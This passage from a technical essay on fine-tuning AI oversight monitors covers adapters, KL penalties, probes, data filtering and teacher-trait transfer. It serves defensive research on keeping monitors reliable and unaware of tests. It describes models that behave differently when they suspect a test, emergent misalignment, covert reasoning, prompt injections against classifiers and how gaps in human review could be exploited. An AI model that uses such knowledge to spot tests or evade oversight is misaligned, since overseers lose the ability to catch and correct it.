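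How far training moves the model also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Thinking Machines found that a LoRA adapter needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full training does. One of the adapter's two matrices also starts at zero, so early steps change the model less than later ones. A cap on steps therefore makes sense only for one recipe at a fixed learning rate, because 200 steps of another recipe could change the model by a different amount.

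### Choosing where to stop

To set a cap, a developer saves the monitor at regular intervals during training and plots its recall on validation transcripts and its score on awareness tests. In the invented figures below, recall is the same in both cases, but the awareness score rises late in one and early in the other.

| Steps | Recall at 1% FPR | Awareness gain if it rises late (points) | Awareness gain if it rises early (points) |
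|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 66% | 1 | 5 |
| 400 | 70% | 2 | 6 |
| 800 | 71% | 6 | 6 |

A cap on training helps only if recall levels off before awareness rises. If awareness rises late, stopping at step 400 instead of 800 lowers recall by 1 point and avoids a 4-point gain in awareness. If awareness rises early, stopping at step 400 avoids none of the gain, and holding the gain to 3 points means accepting a recall of 52%.

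Accuracy seems to level off early. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about 8,000 synthetic examples to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences. Llama-3.1-8B performed best after three to five of ten passes through the data, and models with one billion parameters performed best after two to four of up to 25 passes. It is unknown how awareness changes as monitors are trained, although the tenfold rise in o3's remarks about alignment tests suggests that such changes can build up over a long run.

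McKenzie and colleagues chose these versions by validation loss, the average error on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. This measure can be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues found that classifiers with only a few retrained layers did as well on unfamiliar jailbreaks as fully trained ones, despite having much higher validation loss. Recall on transcripts from a different source is a better guide.

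The developer also needs to save versions of the model at short intervals during training. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in one field makes a model misbehave in others. The internal change behind this misbehavior appeared suddenly during training. If awareness rises as abruptly, a developer comparing versions saved 400 steps apart would see the jump but not know where to stop. As when choosing a probe's layer, the developer should use half of the awareness questions to choose a version and the other half to test it.

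### A penalty on divergence

A KL penalty lowers the reward in proportion to how far the model's outputs have moved. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, in which r is the reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is the original:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In practice, training applies a penalty of β × (log π − log π₀) to each token, which is positive if the model has become more likely to write that token. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty compares the two models in the opposite order from the KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting, so the two measures give different values for the same change.

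Developers normally use the penalty to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward. This is less necessary when a monitor is trained on correct labels, but the penalty also discourages changes that earn no reward, which might include unwanted abilities.

At typical coefficients, the penalty hardly restricts a one-token verdict. If the right verdict earns 1 and the wrong one 0, the objective peaks when training has raised the log-odds of the right verdict by 1/β:

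log(p / (1 − p)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + 1/β

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a β of 0.04 in some experiments and 0.001 in others. At 0.04, training can raise the log-odds of the right verdict by up to 25. A monitor that starts with a 0.30 probability of giving the right verdict on the storage-bucket transcript could therefore end with a probability of almost 1. Keeping it from rising above 0.90 would require a β of about 0.33.

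When the monitor writes out its reasoning, the penalty also applies to that text. If training raised the chance that a trace calls the administrator role a plant from 1% to 10%, the divergence would be 0.10 × log(0.10 / 0.01) + 0.90 × log(0.90 / 0.99), or about 0.14. At a β of 0.04, this subtracts about 0.006 from the reward. The penalty therefore discourages the remark if it makes no difference to accuracy, but an increase of even 0.01 in average reward from the remark outweighs the penalty.

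The choice of reference model also matters. In the experiments with a β of 0.04, training started from scratch, so the penalty measured divergence from a recent copy of the same model. The penalty kept training stable, and without it the error rose instead of falling. But if the reference moves with the monitor, the monitor can drift any distance from the original model in small stages.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large RL runs use no KL penalty. It calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", since limiting how far the model moves reduces the damage from a bad reward without fixing the reward.

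A bigger problem for a monitor is that the penalty applies only to its outputs on the training transcripts. Those outputs could stay close to the original model's while the monitor's answers to questions about its own situation change a lot. A developer could add a second penalty on unrelated prompts, such as ordinary chat questions, in both SFT and RL. Those prompts should not include the awareness tests, because penalizing changes on the tests would train the monitor to keep its old answers to them, whatever else had changed.

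### Few changed weights can change a lot

Counting the weights that changed seems a more direct measure of how far a model has moved. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public models before and after training. RL and related methods left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The paper attributes this mainly to RL training on text close to what the model would have written anyway. KL penalties had little effect on how many weights changed.

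A small share of changed weights doesn't mean a small change in behaviour. RL left 86% of the weights unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, yet over more than 8,000 steps it turned a plain text predictor into a reasoning model. The other 14% is still tens of billions of weights. The count also leaves out changes of 0.00001 or less, and many tiny changes can add up. A developer therefore can't conclude from these figures that RL is less likely than SFT to raise a monitor's awareness.

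### Small adapters

A LoRA adapter replaces a frozen weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a fixed scaling factor. The number r is the adapter's rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full training adjusts 16.8 million weights, a rank-32 adapter about 262,000 numbers and a rank-1 adapter 8,192.

An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions the change can take, but not how far it goes in any of them. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), for example, studies emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter and sets α to 256, compared with 64 for its rank-32 adapter. An adapter can alter every weight in a matrix, but in only a few directions, whereas the RL updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured altered few weights, but in almost every direction available.

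Even a rank-1 adapter has ample capacity for RL. When Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, a rank-1 adapter with about 3 million parameters did as well as full fine-tuning. At one bit per rollout, 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each supply only 320,000 bits, far less than an adapter of that size can store.

The same arithmetic suggests that a small adapter would barely restrict a one-token monitor. Training on 50,000 labels supplies at most 50,000 bits, and at about 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter could hold over 100 times as much. But at roughly 1 bit per token, SFT on 50,000 written traces of 300 tokens each would supply 15 million bits, more than twice what that adapter could hold. Thinking Machines did find that low-rank adapters fell behind on large SFT datasets.

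In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with only one parameter, which raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 4 points. With 13 parameters, RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and SFT raised it to 83%. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, since the same model started at 88.2% under different settings. Format learning is less likely to explain the gain in the average over six mathematics tests, which rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters, compared with 55.2% for full training. However, the 40.3% and 55.2% figures come from another team's runs.

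Thirteen numbers can't store much mathematics, so the training must mostly have brought out skill the model already had. This is a serious weakness of small adapters as a safety measure, because a small monitor may already represent the difference between tests and ordinary use, and a tiny change might be enough to make it act on that difference.

Research on behavioural self-awareness adds to the worry. This is a model's ability to describe a tendency it has learned, such as taking economic risks, without being trained to describe it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov and colleagues (2025) produced nearly as much self-awareness with a rank-1 adapter on one layer as with rank-32 adapters throughout the model, though they reported the best layer for each task. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*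 (2026), adding one fixed vector to the activations reproduces the full effect.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that rank does matter for a related ability, which is updating explanations of one's own behaviour when that behaviour changes. The model's behaviour changed at every rank from 32 to 256, but only the higher-rank adapters produced explanations that fitted the new behaviour better than the old. A low rank may therefore block some kinds of self-knowledge but not others. Neither experiment tested whether a model can recognise an evaluation.

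Small adapters have other advantages. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) found that divergence from the original model grew with rank in short RL runs on models with one to three billion parameters. In those runs, LoRA preserved accuracy without a KL penalty. *Structure Over Scale* reports that raising the rank past a threshold can make RL training collapse. A developer can also switch an adapter off, as *Tina* (2025) notes. This restores the original model exactly, so it is easy to test both versions on the same awareness questions.

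### A probe on a frozen model

The strictest limit is to leave the model's weights alone and train only a probe on its activations. In a simple version, the probe averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens in a transcript and computes

score = σ(w · average activation + b)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training sets only w and b. For Llama-3.1-8B, these amount to 4,097 numbers, all of them outside the model.

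The model's own abilities don't change, so the original's results on awareness tests still apply to the monitor, and the developer doesn't need to check for new gains. The model also keeps any awareness it already had.

Averaging token scores works poorly when the evidence is a small part of a long transcript. Suppose the five tokens that create the administrator role score 0.9 and the other 1,995 tokens score 0.1. The average is 0.102, close to that of a harmless transcript. Cunningham and colleagues got better results by taking the highest value of a running average that gives equal weight to each new token's score and the previous average. In this example, the highest value would be 0.875.

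How much accuracy a probe loses depends on what it replaces. For detecting jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues' best probes performed between two fully trained classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the model the probes read. A fully trained copy of that model did much better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) likewise found that probes were about as robust as small fine-tuned classifiers, and that combining the two could be stronger than either alone. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, reported that probes beat several much larger language models at spotting harmful requests, but those models had not been fine-tuned for the test data.

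The gap between probes and language-model monitors is clearest at a strict threshold. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUROC similar to that of medium-sized fine-tuned models, but at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probe also made crude mistakes, such as classifying a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes because of the word "emergency".

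A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an average AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.916 for the one on the 70-billion-parameter model. The 8B result is more relevant to a trusted monitor. Most of these probes read the activations of the model they monitor, so they need almost no extra compute. A developer who doesn't trust the agent would instead probe a small separate model as it processes the transcript, which takes about as much compute as running a monitor that outputs one token.

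Probes need few examples of misbehaviour, which helps when real sabotage is rare. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probes with 32 examples from the setting where the probes would be used. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* found that with ten or fewer positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than using equal numbers of each.

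A probe can detect only what the frozen model has already computed. The administrator role looks suspicious only when compared with the user's request, and a small model may not make that comparison unprompted. Cunningham and colleagues addressed a similar problem by adding a question about harm at the end of the input and probing the last token, which should reflect the model's answer. This performed about as well as the running average. A developer could end the transcript by asking whether the agent did anything the user had not requested.

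Cunningham and colleagues also tried retraining only the model's last layer. This performed nearly as well as full training, and retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. A monitor built this way would keep all its earlier layers unchanged, but the developer would still have to repeat the awareness tests, because the new last layer could let the model answer with information it already held but did not previously output.

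These comparisons used chat messages, and the gap may be wider on agent transcripts. A developer could measure it by training a probe, a last layer and a one-token adapter on the same small model and comparing their recall at a 1% false positive rate. If the probe's recall came within a few points of the adapter's, the developer would have little reason to change the model at all.

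## Restricting what the monitor is trained on

A small adapter or a KL penalty limits how much training changes a monitor, but the data largely determine what it learns. A monitor has to learn what misconduct looks like, including attacks on oversight, which are among the kinds that worry developers most. In their prompt for agent transcripts, Martin and Roger name such attacks and ask the monitor to look for gaps between what the agent did and what its overseers could see. This guidance helps a monitor catch the administrator role in the storage-bucket transcript, but it would also help a model trying to hide one.

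### What a developer can leave out

Papers and posts about how developers train and test models are the easiest material to leave out of a monitor's training data. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) argued for excluding such research so that a future system could not accurately predict its developers' countermeasures. One drawback it acknowledged is that the model would be worse at assisting with alignment research, but a monitor that only labels transcripts doesn't need to do that.

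The monitor needs only some details of its own deployment. It has to know local rules, such as which accounts may hold administrator rights, or it can't tell an unauthorized role from a routine one. It doesn't need to know the threshold for a flag, how many flags people review or how often developers plant test transcripts. Martin and Roger's prompt for written scores reveals some of this, because it describes scores above 50 as suspicious and 50 is also the cut-off for the reward. With a one-token verdict, the developer can set the threshold later without telling the monitor.

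| What the developer withholds | What it might otherwise teach | What the omission costs |
|---|---|---|
| Research on training and testing AI models | How developers look for unsafe models | Probably little |
| The monitor's threshold, reviewers and audits | When a wrong verdict would go unnoticed | Probably little, if the local rules stay in |
| All transcripts of misbehaving agents | Ways to conceal an action | About a quarter of the gain in AUROC |
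| A stronger model's reasoning traces | That model's habits and suspicions | 9 to 14 points in Diwan and colleagues' tests |

The last two rows come from single experiments, so the costs could be quite different for another monitor.

### Learning about misconduct from human attackers

A developer can replace many agent transcripts with examples of human misconduct. In Martin and Roger's cyberattack dataset, for example, each item is a user's request and an assistant's reply. The prompt covers hacking, phishing, stolen data and stalking. It lists avoiding detection as one sign of a harmful request, but it contains nothing about AI agents, their overseers or tests of a model.

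These conversations alone produced 75% of the gain that agent transcripts did. If agent transcripts raised an untrained monitor's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.90, for example, the cyberattack conversations would raise it to 0.85. Chemical-weapons conversations and film reviews helped less, so the substitute has to resemble the real task. The 75% figure is based on AUROC, so it may overstate how well the substitute works at a low false positive rate.

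Training on both cyberattack conversations and a small set of agent transcripts worked better than training on the transcripts alone. Accuracy was still rising when the conversations outnumbered the transcripts 14 to 1 (roughly 42,000 to 3,000). Martin and Roger had thought such a mixture might produce little more than a cyberattack classifier.

A small team could read 3,000 transcripts, cut agents' remarks about tests, and describe misconduct by what the agent did, for example "changed something the user had not asked it to change and left it out of the report". Rewording the question after training did not affect the monitors' accuracy, so plainer criteria may not reduce it much. However, Martin and Roger did not try removing references to oversight from the criteria.

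The same mixture also made the monitor better at spotting covert reasoning. The test used 1,500 reasoning traces about biology questions, collected by the evaluation organisation METR. In some of them, a model was also working on a mathematics problem and trying to hide it. The training data contained no examples of this kind. A developer can therefore reserve examples of disguised reasoning for testing, since training on them could improve the monitor's own ability to encode reasoning.

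Training on film reviews also helped surprisingly much on the covert-reasoning test, which makes this harder to interpret. Martin and Roger attribute the gain partly to the original model's very poor calibration, but better calibration alone doesn't raise AUROC. Some of the gain may come from general practice at classifying. If so, a developer could withhold sensitive examples and still get some of the benefit.

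Resistance to manipulation also carried over. Martin and Roger added prompt injections (instructions meant to trick the classifier) to the users' messages in the cyberattack data. After training, the monitor was better at resisting similar injections in an agent's messages, although the benefit depended on the learning rate. A monitor may therefore learn to resist an agent's attempts to influence it without training on examples of such attempts.

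In the cyberattack data, the assistant gives detailed, compliant replies to harmful requests. The monitor should not be trained to predict these replies, just as it should not be trained to predict an agent's misleading reports.

A developer can also control much of what these conversations contain, because a model writes them to specification. Martin and Roger generated 53,333 of them from a list of personas and scenarios, had Claude Opus 4.5 grade each on six yes-or-no criteria, and kept 46,623. A developer could add a seventh criterion for whether the text mentions how developers train, test or monitor AI systems.

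### Monitors that flag too much or ignore the prompt

A monitor trained on narrow data can infer its rule from the examples instead of taking it from the prompt. After training on cyberattack conversations, Martin and Roger's monitor tended to flag chemical weapons and misinformation too, although it was prompted to look only for cyberattacks. It also ignored new questions about familiar conversations, such as whether the user was French.

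Over-flagging produces false alarms, and a monitor that ignores its prompt may keep flagging administrator roles after the developer has changed the rules to allow them for one team.

General instruction-following data largely repaired both faults and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. Martin and Roger could keep this data from swamping the verdicts either by putting the verdicts first or by multiplying the verdicts' error by 125. Putting the verdicts first preserved much more of the training in the 235-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion one, so the repair may undo more of a small monitor's training.

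The instruction data also need checking, because they supply nearly all the text that the monitor learns to write. Editing only the agent transcripts leaves most of that text unchecked.

Mixing benign data into fine-tuning can hide misbehaviour without removing it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which this suppressed emergent misalignment on the standard test, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training examples.

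In some cases, adding clean data even makes a fault appear more often. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a small model on examples of cheating at coding tasks, all with a prompt telling it to care only about passing the grading script. The model then gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, a rate similar to that before training. When the researchers mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data showed cheating, the rate rose to 16% under the grading-script prompt and did not change under the ordinary one.

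Their explanation is that the model learns from the clean examples what the special prompt goes with. Without them, every example contains the prompt, so the model has nothing to compare it against. Monitor training has a similar structure, because the verdict examples all carry the monitoring prompt and the instruction examples don't. An unwanted habit could become tied to the monitoring prompt and not show up in ordinary conversation. A developer who adds instruction data should therefore run the awareness tests both with and without the monitoring prompt.

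### Documents that taught a model to signal tests

Training a model on text about tests can change how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) set out to build a model that uses a symbol to show when it suspects a test, without mentioning the suspicion in its reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 write 164,470 documents about an invented company whose X100 models add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The documents covered 11 facts, with 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type.

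After training on these documents, Qwen3.5-27B could use the sign as described, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was being evaluated. The researchers then used SFT and DPO on edited traces to remove most of that reasoning while keeping the sign. The table shows how often the final model used the sign.

| Prompts | No name given | Told it is an X100 | Told it is an X100 under evaluation |
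|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (MMLU) | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Harmful tasks for agents (AgentHarm) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

The original model almost never used the sign, so training clearly added a rule about tests. It is less clear that training taught the model to recognise them. The sign appeared most on structured questions, which the original model's output had already described as looking like test questions. On harmful requests, the original model's output more often raised the suspicion that someone was testing its behaviour, yet the trained model rarely used the sign there unless an evaluation was announced in the prompt.

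The documents also weren't the only cause of the pattern. The later training used benchmark answers that contained the sign and chat answers that didn't, so it directly taught the model where to use the sign. Agent tasks looked unlike anything in that training, and Donnelly and colleagues attribute the low rates in the last row to this difference.

Learning a rule is relevant to scheming even if the model gets no better at recognizing tests. To behave differently whenever it suspects a test, a model needs both the rule and the ability to recognize tests, and this one learned the rule from descriptions of other models. It also applied the rule to itself on most knowledge questions without being told that it was an X100, though the later training may have helped. Telling it the name usually made the sign more common. A developer can weaken that link by keeping any name that appears in documents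 about monitors out of the monitor's prompt.

This experiment used far more text about tests than a monitor's training data would normally contain, but smaller changes can matter too. *Out-of-context and out-of-scope* describes manipulating models by adding descriptions of behaviour to a small part of their instruction data.

How a monitor is trained on a passage probably matters as much as whether the passage is in its training data. Training on a document teaches a model to predict the document's words, whereas training on a one-token verdict corrects only the verdict. A monitor trained only on verdicts should therefore learn less from an agent's remarks about how it is tested than it would if trained to predict the same remarks in a document or reasoning trace. A developer could check this by training one copy of the monitor to predict the transcripts and another to give only verdicts,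 then comparing what each can report about the tests.

### What a teacher passes on

The remarks about tests that Olmo 3 copied from DeepSeek-R1 were at least visible in the training data. Some traits pass from a teacher model to a student through data that contain no sign of them, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a teacher to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers and trained a student on 10,000 of them. The student often came to prefer the same animal.

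*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, which is close in size to many monitors. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so testing the student only for the teacher's known faults may miss others.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. Before training, their Qwen model chose the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, it chose the wolf 50.4% of the time with a rank-32 adapter and 22.0% with a rank-256 adapter. Full fine-tuning removed the effect, and changing the context greatly reduced it. Without the system prompt, the rank-32 student chose the wolf only 12.9% of the time.

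Monitor training meets several of the conditions the effect needs. Martin and Roger used rank-32 adapters, and a monitor normally runs with the same prompt it saw in training. However, the best rank varied by animal, and the researchers saw no effect in Llama 3.1. Bare verdicts can also carry far less hidden information than written traces.

Kinds of transfer other than subliminal learning may matter more in practice. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to the same 10,000 prompts from different teachers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student picked up its tendencies to doubt that the year was 2026 and to blackmail people in a contrived test scenario. It picked up neither when the answers came from Olmo's training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the student started from different weights, which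 counts against subliminal learning as the cause. A third trait, expressing negative emotion under repeated criticism, depended little on which teacher was used.

The researchers then looked at the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers on those prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail when they replaced the answers to 540 prompts that led to role-play, or deleted those prompts. Apparently, when examples are deleted, the student handles the situations they covered in a way that fits the rest of the teacher's answers.

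This suggests that a developer who finds a teacher's remarks about tests in some traces could keep the prompts for those traces and have another model answer them. The choice of model matters, because a second teacher has its own habits.

A teacher model can also pass on a bad reasoning habit. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a teacher that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made excuses for breaking a rule against them. Students with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters learned to make excuses too, and this could happen even when none of the training dilemmas had an answer that broke a rule. A monitor with this habit might identify the administrator role but then justify not flagging it. Checking that each training trace ends in the right verdict would not reveal the problem.

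### Labels from the monitor itself

A developer can train a monitor without a teacher by having it label its own training data, as Martin and Roger did over five rounds. In each round, the monitor reasons in writing before giving a verdict, then is trained to give that verdict in one token. This can improve its one-token verdicts because the monitor judges better when it reasons first.

The method discards the reasoning traces once they have produced a verdict, so the monitor is never trained to imitate them. It also does not pick up a stronger model's habits. The method makes the monitor's skill less dependent on written reasoning, but it suits a developer who has many transcripts and few reliable labels.

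Self-labelling may also avoid the misalignment that wrong labels could cause, because a monitor's own labels rarely contradict what it believes. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models on false statements and found that they became more misaligned the more they still believed the truth afterwards. Training a monitor on a storage-bucket transcript labelled "harmless" might have a similar effect if the monitor can see the problem. This is only an analogy, since the study used false facts and not mistaken verdicts.

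For the same reason, self-labelling can't correct an error that the monitor makes consistently. If the monitor always treats the administrator role as routine set-up, it will label the transcript harmless in every round, and training on that label will strengthen the mistake. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns of a similar danger in training a model to agree with itself, and its experiments include a model that first learned to give subtly risky financial advice. A developer should therefore keep a few hundred transcripts with trusted human labels, leave them out of the cycle, and stop if the monitor's accuracy on them falls.

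The self-labelling experiments began with a model that its developers had no particular reason to distrust. If the original monitor already had a hidden reason to approve certain edits, training on its labels would preserve that reason too.

### What filters miss

Deleting the training examples that seem to cause an unwanted trait often fails to remove it. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned an early version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and looked for the ones that caused seven habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They tried several methods of identifying these examples, including a language-model judge and probes. For most habits, removing the top 10% or 25% of examples and retraining reduced the habit little more than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything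 like the phrase about feelings, but the model still had the habit after 10% were removed.

Training on coding problems alone also brought out many of these habits, at least to some degree. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already associated these habits with being an assistant, so that any assistant-like data could bring them all out. Refusing harmful requests was the exception, since it did not appear after training on code alone and filtering reduced it.

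Probes could already distinguish tests from ordinary use in the Base versions of Olmo, which suggests that deleting a few remarks about tests from the fine-tuning data would not remove the ability underlying evaluation awareness. Deleting them might still change how readily the model writes about tests.

Filtering worked much better when the bad data came from a separate source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and the model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A language-model judge chose 6,000 examples to remove, 97.3% of them financial advice, and the rate fell to zero. Removing half the data at random only lowered the rate to 13.9%. A developer will probably get more from excluding a whole source, such as posts about AI evaluations or one teacher's traces, than from searching a mixed dataset for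 suspicious examples.

Filters that look for harmful content can miss data with harmful effects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset of false statements, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%. More generally, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

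A model can also combine facts that mean little separately. Balcells Obeso and colleagues cite earlier work in which individually harmless biographical facts led to broad misalignment. In a monitor's data, one transcript might show that flagged edits go to a review queue, another that nobody staffs the queue at weekends, and a third that reviewers see only a sample of approved edits. Together, these facts come close to describing how to avoid review, but a filter that reads one example at a time would pass all three transcripts.

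Restricting the fine-tuning data, for example by withholding papers on AI testing, can't remove what the base model learned from the internet. Filtering the pretraining data is more thorough, but it requires training a new model or finding one trained on data that someone else has filtered.

Pretraining filters seem to do fairly little harm to a model's other abilities. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* removed about 10% of the data with a blocklist aimed at dangerous biological knowledge, and performance on most benchmarks suffered little. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed text about weapons of mass destruction, which lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline and preserved useful abilities.

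Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents can be more precise, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, it preserves more of the wanted capability. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as good at the unwanted subject as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The method worked better as models grew, so it would work least well on the smallest monitors.

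That work also addresses a central conflict in monitor training, which is that a model may need to know about bad content to respond to it properly. The filtered models could still learn to do so afterwards. But refusing a question on a forbidden subject is easier than noticing a role nobody requested in a long transcript, and a monitor that had never read about oversight might miss attempts to evade it. A developer with a filtered model could test this by training it and an otherwise identical unfiltered model on the same cyberattack conversations, then comparing their recall on agents that disable logs.
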